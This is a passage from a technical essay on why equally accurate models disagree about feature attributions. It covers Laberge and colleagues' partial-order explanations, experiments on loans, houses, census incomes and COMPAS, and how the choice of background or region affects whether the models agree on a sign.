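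Pairs that fail the last test remain incomparable. The result is a partial order, meaning a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. Once the signs s_i and s_j are settled, |φ_i| equals s_i φ_i, so feature i is never more important than feature j if

largest value of (s_i φ_i − s_j φ_j) over the Rashomon set ≤ 0

For the models that Laberge and colleagues study, this is the same kind of calculation as finding the largest gap.

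With d features, a single model supports d statements about signs and d(d − 1)/2 comparisons of importance, or d(d + 1)/2 statements in all. They define the method's utility as the share of these statements, over all cases in the data, that remain when every good model must agree. Utility cannot rise as the tolerance grows. A case with a disputed gap contributes nothing, so the applicant with savings scores zero even though both models agree on all six statements about her.

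The loan example shows how much the first step, the gap test, lowers the utility. Without it, both sign statements would be kept for every applicant. The comparison between income and debt is in dispute for about 19% of applicants: the 9.5% with disputed gaps, and another 9.5% whose two features push the prediction in the same direction by nearly equal amounts. The utility would therefore be (2 + 0.81)/3, or about 0.94. The gap test removes both sign statements for the 9.5% with disputed gaps, which lowers the utility to 0.87.

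### House prices and census incomes

Laberge and colleagues applied the method to 1,446 houses with 15 numerical features. They first removed features highly correlated with others, then fitted additive models with curved effects for four features. They allowed an excess error, reported as $200, that they consider negligible for houses priced from $50,000 to $500,000. They chose this tolerance at a bend in the utility curve, so that a slightly larger one wouldn't overturn many statements. This rule is practical, but it makes the set of models that count as good depend partly on how many statements survive. Laberge later preferred to choose the tolerance on statistical grounds, which avoids this.

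The cheapest house sold for $52,000, and the models' predictions for it ranged from $40,000 to $83,000. No feature ranked above its quality rating of 4 out of 10 or its very small first floor. The best-fitting model also gave the lack of a garage a clearly negative attribution, but the sign was not the same in every model, so the explanation left the garage out.

For a house that sold for $466,000, the quality rating of 10 ranked first in every model. A very large first floor, a very large garage and the lack of a second floor came next, but the method could not rank these three against each other. The garage stayed in the ranking for this house because its attribution was positive in all the models. In additive models with curved effects, a feature's attribution can therefore have the same sign across all models for one house but not for another. The predictions for this house ranged from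 $350,000 to $415,000, so every model underestimated the price by at least $51,000. Agreement shows what good models of this class have in common, which can still be wrong about a particular house.

For the census data, they allowed a misclassification rate of up to 17%, which let them consider every forest made from at least 798 of their 1,000 trees. The utility was 0.54, so all of these forests agreed on slightly over half of the statements that a single forest supports. They repeated the training with five separate pools of 1,000 trees and got very similar curves of error against utility.

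The gap test probably explains only a small part of the loss. In the version of the experiment in Laberge's thesis, 9.2% of people had disputed gaps, so they can account for at most 9.2 percentage points of lost utility. Most of the missing 46 points must come from features with disputed signs and from pairs that the method couldn't rank. In the thesis's house-price experiment, the test excluded 32% of houses, so abstaining may have reduced utility much more there.

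One person in the census data had predictions between 0.76 and 0.86. In every forest, long education contributed most to this person's high prediction and marriage came second, but the order of age, occupation and working hours differed between forests. Another person, whose prediction was near the cutoff of 0.5, was self-employed. The attribution for self-employment was positive in some forests and negative in others, so the method left that feature out, although its attribution was negative in the average forest.

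A woman who earned more than $50,000 had predictions of only 0.04 to 0.20. Being married raised her prediction, and her shorter education and working hours lowered it. Her sex had an attribution close to zero in every forest, but the result covers only forests built from one pool of trees. The data also include a relationship feature with values such as "husband" and "wife", through which sex could still affect the prediction. Laberge and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that a company she sued could argue in court that none of its models relied on gender for her prediction.

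### How often attributions change sign

Keeping only the signs that good models agree on is of little use if they rarely agree. Brunet and colleagues measured how often models agree on two credit datasets and one of car insurance claims. They trained 1,224 models, including logistic regressions and two kinds of neural network, and kept the best 3% for each dataset. They also trained the best design 100 times, changing only the random seed. For 1,000 people in each dataset, they computed Shapley attributions against the same 100 reference inputs for every model, so that differences in the background sample couldn't cause disagreement.

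The table gives the chance that two models from the same collection contradict each other about a person. Two models contradict each other if any of the three or five most important features in either explanation has opposite signs in the two explanations.

| Dataset | Same design, top 3 | Same design, top 5 | Mixed designs, top 3 | Mixed designs, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 2.3% | 9.3% | 36.5% | 54.9% |
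| Give Me Some Credit | 2.4% | 10.4% | 11.1% | 29.0% |
| Safe Driver | 0.2% | 0.6% | 13.0% | 23.6% |

When only the seed changes, the leading features nearly always keep their signs, so abstaining on a whole case would often discard reliable information. When the design can also change, opposite signs are common even among the top three features. These figures compare two models at a time. Requiring all 36 best models to agree would leave fewer features with an agreed sign, and requiring a whole Rashomon set to agree would leave fewer still.

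Stable predictions don't reliably indicate stable attributions. In two of the three datasets, Brunet and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much the models' predictions for a person varied and how well their explanations agreed. In the third, Give Me Some Credit, explanations agreed somewhat less when predictions varied more. A bank therefore can't assume that an applicant's attributions are stable just because all its models give her similar scores.

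More training data can help. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations from several types of well-performing model on five public datasets. Explanations varied widely when the models had fewer than 128 training records, and gradually became more alike as the number grew. However, its similarity measures use the absolute sizes of attributions, so two models could count as similar while giving a feature opposite signs. The results suggest that models may come to agree on which features matter as data increases, but they don't show whether the models will agree on the signs.

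For neural networks, nobody can search the whole Rashomon set exactly, so the method needs a sample of models. Laberge and colleagues suggest training a few that are as different as possible. Li, Barnard and Deng, in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, present a sampler that works for any type of model and looks for a small set with diverse attributions. On a synthetic task and five real datasets, it found ranges of explanations at least comparable to those from exhaustive methods, with up to about 100 times fewer models. A diverse sample makes it easier to find a model that disagrees, but even if every model in the sample agrees, one outside it may not.

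### Whether a single model should have a veto

Under the rule of Laberge and colleagues, one model can block a statement that holds for 999 others. They reply that if the tolerance defines what counts as a good model, that one model is good too, and its existence is enough to put the statement in question. If it is worse than the others, a slightly lower tolerance will remove it.

They also have a technical reason for requiring every model to agree, which is that majority votes can produce circular rankings. For example, if three models rank features in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. This can't happen when every model must agree.

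This reason applies only to rankings, so one might still let a majority decide the signs. But majorities can be inconsistent there as well:

| Model | φ₁ | φ₂ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Second | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Third | −3 | +1 | −2 |

Two of the three models give the first feature a positive attribution, two give the second feature a positive attribution, and two give a negative gap. In an explanation based on these majorities, both features would raise the prediction and yet the prediction would be below average, which is impossible when there are no other features. Statements that hold in every model can't conflict in this way, because each model satisfies all of them.

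When models disagree on the sign, the size of the majority can still be worth reporting. In the loan example, about 72% of the formulas in the Rashomon set, measured by area, put the applicant above average. Reporting that figure is more informative than reporting nothing, provided that the bank doesn't present it as the probability that she is a better risk than average. Measuring by area treats every formula in the set as equally plausible, although some fit the records better than others.

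### Averaging the models or their rankings

Other researchers combine the explanations of several models into one. According to Laberge and colleagues, Shaikhina and colleagues average the models' predictions and explain the average model. This gives the same numbers as averaging the separate explanations, because Shapley attributions are linear in the model (the last of Shapley's four conditions). Schulz and colleagues rank the features by importance in each model and average the ranks.

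Laberge tests both on the four neural networks from earlier. The function that generated the data treats x₁ and x₂ identically, and the explained input has the same value for both, so the two should be equally important. The fourth feature has no effect. In the table, a higher rank means greater importance.

| Feature | Attribution in the average model | Mean rank | Place in the partial order |
|---|---|---|---|
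| x₂ | 4.59 | 2.75 | Above x₃ |
| x₁ | 3.98 | 2.25 | Above x₃ |
| x₃ | 2.22 | 1.00 | Below x₁ and x₂ |
| x₄ | −0.10 | 0.00 | Left out |

Both averages rank x₂ above x₁ because three of the four networks do. The partial order leaves x₁ and x₂ incomparable because the fourth network, which has one of the lowest test errors, ranks them the other way. The partial order also leaves out x₄, whose sign varies between networks.

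Laberge finds that the uncertainty measures for the two averaging methods don't show which comparisons to trust. The variance of the attributions is largest for x₁ and x₂, even though all four networks rank both above x₃. The score for agreement between rankings is 0.83 out of 1 for both x₁ and x₂, which looks reassuring even though the order of these two features is spurious.

The example favours the partial order, because the data come from a function for which the correct answer is a tie. The average network does rely more on x₂ at this input, so its attributions describe that network correctly and mislead only readers who take them as a description of the data.

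Laberge and colleagues proved that their method never contradicts the average ranks or the average attributions, as long as all the averaged models are in the Rashomon set. A feature that is at least as important as another in every model also ranks at least as high on average. The same order holds for the average attributions, because the models agree on each feature's sign, so positive and negative values can't cancel. The proof shows that the partial order is the more cautious option, but it can't show whether the additional conclusions drawn from the averages are right.

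Explaining an average model answers the analyst's question only if there is some reason to trust that model more than the formulas that put the applicant below average. An average model always has a definite gap, which seems to remove the presupposition problem, but it is just one more formula in the bank's Rashomon set. Averaging all the formulas in the set gives back the weights 1.0 and −0.9, because these are at the centre of the disc. The applicant's gap is then +0.1 again, and the explanation would be that her income put her above average.

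There is sometimes a reason to prefer an average of several models to any one of them. In Laberge's example, the average network had a test error of 0.43, compared with 0.47 for the best single network. Poiret and colleagues also found that models that combine several others often agreed more with one another. If a bank deploys an average model, the question about its score is as well-defined as for any other single model.

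Averaging ranks ignores signs, so it requires no assumption about the gap. If the more important feature gets a rank of 1 and the other gets 0, the applicant's mean ranks are 0.72 for income and 0.28 for debt. These are also the shares of formulas that put her above and below average, because the two features push in opposite directions and the more important one determines which side she falls on. She could learn from the ranks alone that income matters most, but not that it helped her.

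### Explaining why two formulas disagree

The bank could instead explain the disagreement itself. "Why does the first formula put her above average when the second puts her below?" presupposes only that the two gaps have opposite signs, and anyone can check that. Because attributions are linear in the model, the explanation is the difference between the two sets of attributions:

φ_i(h₁ − h₂, x) = φ_i(h₁, x) − φ_i(h₂, x)

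The applicant's gap is 0.2 higher with weights of 1.0 on income and −0.9 on debt than with weights of 0.9 and −1.0. Income contributes 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 of this difference, and debt contributes −0.9 − (−1.0) = 0.1.

The answer depends on which two formulas the bank compares, and the Rashomon set contains infinitely many pairs. A natural choice is the best-fitting formula and the closest one that reduces her gap to 0, which has weights of 0.95 and −0.95. The second formula's excess error is 0.005, which is her critical tolerance. The bank could then tell her that she is above average because its formula gives income slightly more weight than debt, and that equal weights would fit its records almost as well.

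This doesn't replace an explanation of her score. Someone whose income and debt are both −1 would get the same account with the signs reversed, although her circumstances are the opposite. The comparison also works only if the bank uses the same background for both formulas.

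## Can a different background restore agreement?

When good models disagree on whether a prediction is above or below average, Laberge recommends comparing the input with something other than the average. He reasons that models are likely to contradict each other when the gap between the prediction and the average is small, so he proposes to "increase the Gap by changing B", the background. He tried this on the houses and census records for which the models disagreed about the gap's sign.

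For the houses, he changed the background from the whole training set to the houses with predicted prices in the lowest quarter. The models then agreed on the sign for 97% of the disputed houses. For the census records, he switched to a background of 500 people whom the full forest predicted would earn more than $50,000. The disputed gaps became strongly negative, and the forests agreed on the sign of every one.

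These high rates are expected because the disputed predictions were mostly close to the average, while the new groups' predictions were far from it. For example, someone with the average probability of 0.23 is more than 0.27 below everyone in a group whose probabilities all exceed 0.5. The rates also count only the sign of the gap, so models that all place a house above the cheapest quarter may still attribute the difference to different features. Changing the background also changes the question, from why the house's predicted value differs from the average to why it is higher than that of cheap houses.

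### Why direction matters and distance doesn't

For linear models, the exact condition for agreement is worked out here from the ellipsoid formula. A linear model's average prediction over a background equals its prediction for the background's mean, b. The gap therefore depends on the background only through the difference a = x − b. Over all the formulas in the Rashomon set, the gap ranges over

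wᵀa ± √τ × √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a)

where w contains the best-fit weights, τ is the excess tolerance and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features in the training data. None of these depends on the background, so a new background leaves the set of good formulas as it was and changes only a. The formulas agree on the sign if

|wᵀa| ÷ √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a) > √τ

Doubling *a* doubles both the top and bottom of the fraction, so the ratio stays the same. Agreement therefore depends on the direction from the background's mean to the input, not on the distance between them. The formulas begin to disagree at the critical tolerance, which is the square of the ratio.

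Here are several backgrounds for the bank's applicant, whose income and debt are both +1, with the excess tolerance at 0.04 as before:

| Background | Mean income, mean debt | Best-fit gap | Range of the gap | Critical tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0, 0 | 0.10 | −0.18 to 0.38 | 0.005 |
| Someone one unit below average on both | −1, −1 | 0.20 | −0.37 to 0.77 | 0.005 |
| Approved applicants | 0.5, −0.2 | −0.58 | −0.84 to −0.32 | 0.20 |
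| Same debt, average income | 0, 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Same income, average debt | 1, 0 | −0.90 | −1.10 to −0.70 | 0.81 |
| Same debt, slightly lower income | 0.9, 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 1.00 |

Comparing the applicant with someone one unit below average on both features doubles the gap, but the good formulas still disagree about its sign. Comparing her with people who have the same debt and a slightly lower income gives a gap of only 0.10, the same as in the top row, yet every good formula makes it positive. The formulas therefore disagree because the differences between the applicant and the background nearly cancel, as a higher income and a higher debt do, and not because the gap is small. Laberge's advice to enlarge the gap works when the new background also changes the direction of the comparison.

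Income and debt are uncorrelated and have equal variances here, so directions can be compared by ordinary angles. Moving at right angles to the best-fit weights leaves the best-fit score unchanged. The formulas disagree about which of two applicants scores higher when the line between them is within about 8.6° of that direction. The line from the average applicant to this one is 3° from it, so the formulas disagree about whether this applicant scores above the average.

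Models that agree on the sign under each of two backgrounds can disagree when the backgrounds are mixed. If half the reference people have her debt and an average income, and the other half have her income and an average debt, their mean is 0.5 on both features. The gap then ranges from −0.09 to 0.19.

These two matched groups also give opposite results. Every formula puts her above people with the same debt and an average income, and below people with the same income and an average debt. The ranges, 0.8 to 1.2 and −1.1 to −0.7, are exactly those of her income and debt attributions against all applicants, because matching on one feature sets its attribution to zero and leaves the other feature's attribution as the whole gap. The matched backgrounds restore agreement by isolating one feature at a time, and the bank could have reported the same two facts from the original background if it hadn't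 abstained.

### Some background gives either sign

The bank can go further and look for the background with the most robust sign. Write V = wᵀΣw for the variance of the best-fit predictions in the training data. Then:

1. Choose a background with mean b = x − cΣw, for some positive number c. The difference a is then cΣw.
2. The best-fit gap is cV, and the square root in the formula for the range equals c√V.
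3. The smallest gap over the Rashomon set is c√V × (√V − √τ), which is positive whenever τ is less than V.
4. Choosing b = x + cΣw instead reverses every sign, and all the formulas agree that the gap is negative.

In the loan example, V is 1.0² + 0.9² = 1.81. With c = 1, the applicant's gap is between 1.54 and 2.08 for a reference person with an income of 0 and a debt of 1.9, and between −2.08 and −1.54 for one with an income of 2 and a debt of 0.1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other direction allows more extra error.

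Once the excess tolerance reaches V, no background can restore agreement. The formula that ignores both features and gives everyone the same score has an excess error of exactly V, so it belongs to the Rashomon set. Its gap is zero whatever the background, so the formulas can no longer all agree that the gap is positive or that it is negative. This half of the result holds for any class of models that includes constant ones, because once a constant model counts as good enough, there is no agreed difference between any two predictions to explain.

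Few banks would accept a tolerance that large. Under the common 5% allowance, the tolerance stays below V as long as the best linear formula explains more than about 5% of the variance in the outcome. Correlation between features can lower this limit. With the same weights, V would be only 0.19 if income and debt had a correlation of 0.9.

Steps 1 and 4 allow an artificial reference person. If the bank insists on real people, it can use a small c, because distance doesn't matter, and find a group whose average is close to the applicant in the right direction. Such a group exists whenever the records surround her, but not if she outscores everyone in them, because no group of them can have a higher average than hers.

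For additive models with curved effects, the same condition applies to the transformed features, so the direction of the weights still determines whether a different background can restore agreement. The guarantee is weaker because some combinations of transformed values can't occur in a real house. A random forest has no such weights, but each tree has its own gap. A background of people with high predicted incomes raises the average prediction of most trees and so lowers their gaps together, which is why Laberge's change of background worked so well on the census data.

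For linear models, restored agreement is weak evidence in favour of a new background, because some background will make the models agree for almost any applicant, with whichever sign the bank prefers.

### Backgrounds built from the model's predictions

Rules proposed in the literature restrict this choice, but several of them can't resolve a disagreement about the sign. Hentschel proposes a background of real cases with near-average predictions, designed to have the same average prediction as the whole population, so the gap keeps its size and sign for the model the background was built for. If the bank builds a separate background of this kind for each formula, the gaps don't change and still range from −0.18 to 0.38.

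The bank could instead build one background from applicants whom the best-fit formula scores near 0, and use it for every formula. The other formulas' gaps can then change, because their average score for these applicants may not be 0. But the best-fit formula's gap is still +0.1, so the formulas can agree only if all their gaps are positive. This doesn't happen when the features are independent and normally distributed, because the applicants in the background then have a mean income and a mean debt of 0, just as all applicants do.

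If the bank instead centres Hentschel's background on the pass mark of 0.38 for each formula, the gap becomes the applicant's score minus 0.38, so the formulas agree on its sign exactly when they agree on the decision. At a tolerance of 0.04, this gap ranges from −0.56 to 0.003, so she still narrowly passes under at least one formula. At 0.02, it ranges from −0.48 to −0.08, so she fails under every formula, as the question "why did she fail?" assumes.

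A threshold can also be a less stable reference than the average. In Laberge's thesis, one person in the census data had predictions between 0.30 and 0.50, depending on the forest. All of these are above the average of 0.23, so the original comparison with the average was sound. But the highest is at the cutoff of 0.5, so the sign of the gap from the cutoff is hardly stable. Which reference is more stable depends on where the prediction lies.

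If the background is the nearest cases with the opposite decision, anyone a model refuses has a negative gap, because the model accepts all of the references. When every good formula refuses the applicant, as at a tolerance of 0.02, they therefore all agree that she falls short of her references, but the bank could have learned this from the decisions alone. Each formula also selects its own neighbours, so the formulas agree on the sign of the gap while comparing her with different people.

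### One comparison person

A single comparison person can work well when someone wants to understand the difference between two people. Laberge and colleagues took their COMPAS pair, Robert Cannon and James Rivelli, from an article by the news organisation ProPublica that showed pairs of Black and white defendants with their risk scores. Cannon, who is Black, had no earlier offences and faced a misdemeanour charge. Rivelli, who is white and 32 years older, had three earlier offences and faced a felony charge. COMPAS gave Cannon a risk score of 6 and Rivelli a 3.

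The question was therefore why Cannon scored higher than Rivelli, and whether race was the reason. The predicted gap of 2.4 points was clear. In Laberge's thesis version, refitting with another kind of kernel gave a gap of 2.5. Laberge then computed Integrated Gradients attributions along the line from Rivelli to Cannon and checked them against every model whose training objective was within 1% of the best.

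Cannon's age had an attribution of about +3.4, more than the gap, and his lack of earlier offences had an attribution of about −1.2. The models agreed on both signs and that age was the most important feature, but disagreed on whether race contributed.

The comparison identified age as the main reason Cannon's prediction was higher, but it left the question about race open. A clear gap makes the contrastive question well-posed, but the models can still disagree about parts of the answer. Grouping correlated features, Laberge's other remedy for disagreement, can reduce that disagreement but can't change the gap.

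The answer also applies only to this pair. If the comparison person had also been 22, age would have received no attribution, and the sign of the gap might have been different. The models' typical error on new cases was 2.11 points, nearly as large as the gap, so the analysis is better evidence about what these models have in common than about how COMPAS scored the two men.

### Backgrounds for separate regions

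Another group of methods divides the data into regions and gives each region its own background, to reconcile explanation methods that disagree about the same model. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) compares three of these explanation methods. Partial dependence switches one feature to the value being explained and leaves the others at reference values. Permutation importance starts from the explained input, replaces one feature with a reference value and leaves the rest unchanged. Shapley values average over these two cases and all those in between. The three methods agree exactly for an additive model, so any disagreement comes from interactions between features.

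One example is a model that returns x₀ when x₁ is at least 0, and x₂ otherwise. Over the whole dataset, attribution methods disagree about the importance of x₁. When the data is split near x₁ = 0, the model is linear in each part, and the methods agree closely within each.

They find such splits automatically by growing a decision tree called an FD-Tree (for functional decomposition). At each step, it tests splits on the features that interact most and keeps the feature and cut-off that leave the least interaction within the two resulting regions. An input's background is then the data in its region.

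They tested this on six datasets, training 60 models (random forests and gradient-boosted trees) and growing 540 FD-Trees to explain them. Predictions vary less within a region than across the whole dataset, so attributions and the differences between methods shrink even if the regions are random. To separate this effect from a real improvement, they compared FD-Trees with random trees and with ordinary decision trees fitted to the model's output. The ordinary trees shrank the attributions most, but FD-Trees reduced the disagreement most.

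The regions are often easy to recognise. For forests trained on the census data, every FD-Tree first separated married from unmarried people. For bike rentals, every FD-Tree first separated working days from other days, although the later splits varied.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, extend the approach to disagreements between replacement and conditioning, which come from correlated features. They trained three types of model on the bike-rental data and measured how much disagreement remained on held-out records:

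| Source of the disagreement | After one split | With up to eight regions |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 26 to 42% | 3 to 6% |
| Correlated features | 21 to 37% | 2 to 16% |

Herbinger and colleagues say the method works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. Smoothly varying effects may need many regions, which makes the explanation harder to read. The method can use fewer regions if it leaves interactions between pairs of features in place and displays them directly.

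Little of this applies to disagreement between models. The bank's formula is additive, so all three methods already give +1.0 for income and −0.9 for debt, and there is no interaction for an FD-Tree to remove. Yet equally accurate formulas still give the applicant's gap opposite signs, so agreement between explanation methods on each model does not imply agreement between the models.

What does carry over is the use of reference groups with short, readable definitions. The bank can define a few regions and test each one for sign agreement. If income and debt are independent and normally distributed, dividing the applicants at the average gives these results:

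| People in the applicant's region | Range of her gap | Do the formulas agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Above-average debt | 0.61 to 1.02 | Yes, positive |
| Above-average income | −0.90 to −0.49 | Yes, negative |
| Above-average income and debt | −0.04 to 0.08 | No |

The models agree on the sign of the attribution when the background comes from either of two ordinary ways of dividing the applicants, but the two divisions give opposite signs. When both divisions are applied together, the models disagree again. The resulting group resembles the applicant most closely, but its mean lies in the same direction from her as the mean of all applicants.

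The same thing happens with a ball around the explained input, another kind of region that Laberge and colleagues suggest for future work. If the features are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the mean of the people inside the ball lies on the straight line between the applicant and the overall average. Her gap therefore shrinks but keeps its direction, and the formulas disagree exactly as before. A more local background can resolve a disputed sign only if it also changes the direction of the gap.

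### What a new background costs

The most obvious drawback of changing the background is that it changes the question. If an applicant asks how she compares with other applicants, the bank doesn't answer her by explaining why she scores below the people it approved. The new question may well be better for her, particularly if she was refused. But if so, it was already better before anyone discovered the disagreement, and the bank should have been asking it for every refused applicant.

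If the bank changes the background only for disputed cases, it also becomes hard to compare explanations between people. Take two applicants who both have an income of +1, one with a debt of 0.80 and the other with 0.85. Their best-fit scores are 0.28 and 0.235. Against all applicants, every formula agrees that the gap of the first is positive, while the sign for the second is in dispute. Suppose the bank therefore compares the second with approved applicants:

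| Applicant's debt | Background | Attribution to income | Attribution to debt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | All applicants | +1.00 | −0.72 | +0.28 |
| 0.85 | Approved applicants | +0.50 | −0.945 | −0.445 |

The bank would tell the first applicant that her income puts her above average, and the second that her debt puts her below. Their incomes are identical, yet income seems to count half as much for the second applicant. Laberge's two experiments have the same problem if one reads all the explanations together. The explanations would compare about 68% of the houses with the average house, and another 31% with the cheapest quarter.

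Using the new background for everybody makes the explanations comparable again and resolves the disagreement about this applicant, but the formulas then disagree about people who differ from approved applicants in offsetting ways. Under the same assumptions about income and debt, the formulas disagree about 8.5% of all applicants when the background is approved applicants, compared with 9.5% when it is all applicants. Laberge's figures of 97% and 100% leave out the new disagreements because they cover only the cases that were in dispute before the switch.

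Regional backgrounds also make more work for the reader, as Laberge and colleagues acknowledge, because the reader has to understand how the regions are defined and then how the model behaves in each. They consider this extra work necessary for a faithful account, which seems right for a model with strong interactions. With the bank's additive formula, the reader would do the extra work and learn nothing about how the model works.

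The most serious problem is that anyone who can choose the background after seeing the results can usually make the gap either positive or negative, and get every good formula to agree on its sign. Laberge's advice to enlarge the gap doesn't prevent this, since the gap can be enlarged in either direction. He chose a cheap reference group for the houses and one with high predicted incomes for the census records. Comparing average houses with the most expensive quarter would probably have produced agreement too, but the explanations would have been about why the average houses are worth so little. Chosen backgrounds can also mislead an audit, so an auditor needs to know how the reference group was selected.

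### Tests for a new background

Because some background will nearly always produce agreement, the bank needs reasons for its choice that don't depend on the result. It should write down the question and the reference group before anyone computes the new gap. It could also set a fallback in advance, such as comparing refused applicants with approved ones whenever their position relative to all applicants is in dispute. The COMPAS comparison does well by this standard because ProPublica had published the pair and raised the question about race before the analysis began.

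The reference people should also be the same for every model. A group such as "applicants the bank approved last year" meets this condition if it comes from the bank's records. If it means "applicants the formula would approve", each formula has its own group, and agreement on the sign may reflect only how the groups were selected. If the background has to depend on predictions, the bank can select it with one formula and then use it for every formula, as Laberge did with the full forest for the census data.

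Small changes to the group's definition shouldn't bring the dispute back. For example, the US credit rules describe a group at or slightly above the passing score but don't set its width. Suppose again that income and debt are independent and normally distributed. If the people in this group score 0.38 on average, the applicant's gap ranges from −0.57 to 0.005, so its sign is in dispute. If they score 0.45 on average, the gap ranges from −0.64 to −0.06, so every formula gives a negative gap. An explanation shouldn't rely on a sign that is agreed only for some widths. The bank can detect this problem by reporting the critical tolerance for several reasonable widths, and by calculating the average score from everyone in the group instead of a small sample.

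Agreement on the gap is necessary but not sufficient, so the bank also has to repeat the sign tests for each feature against the new background. In the COMPAS comparison, this second check excluded race from the agreed explanation.

Finally, the comparison should be one the applicant recognises and cares about, and the bank should tell her which people it compared her with. It should also tell her that equally good formulas disagree on whether she scores above the average applicant, because changing the background changes the question, and she may still want to know about the original one.
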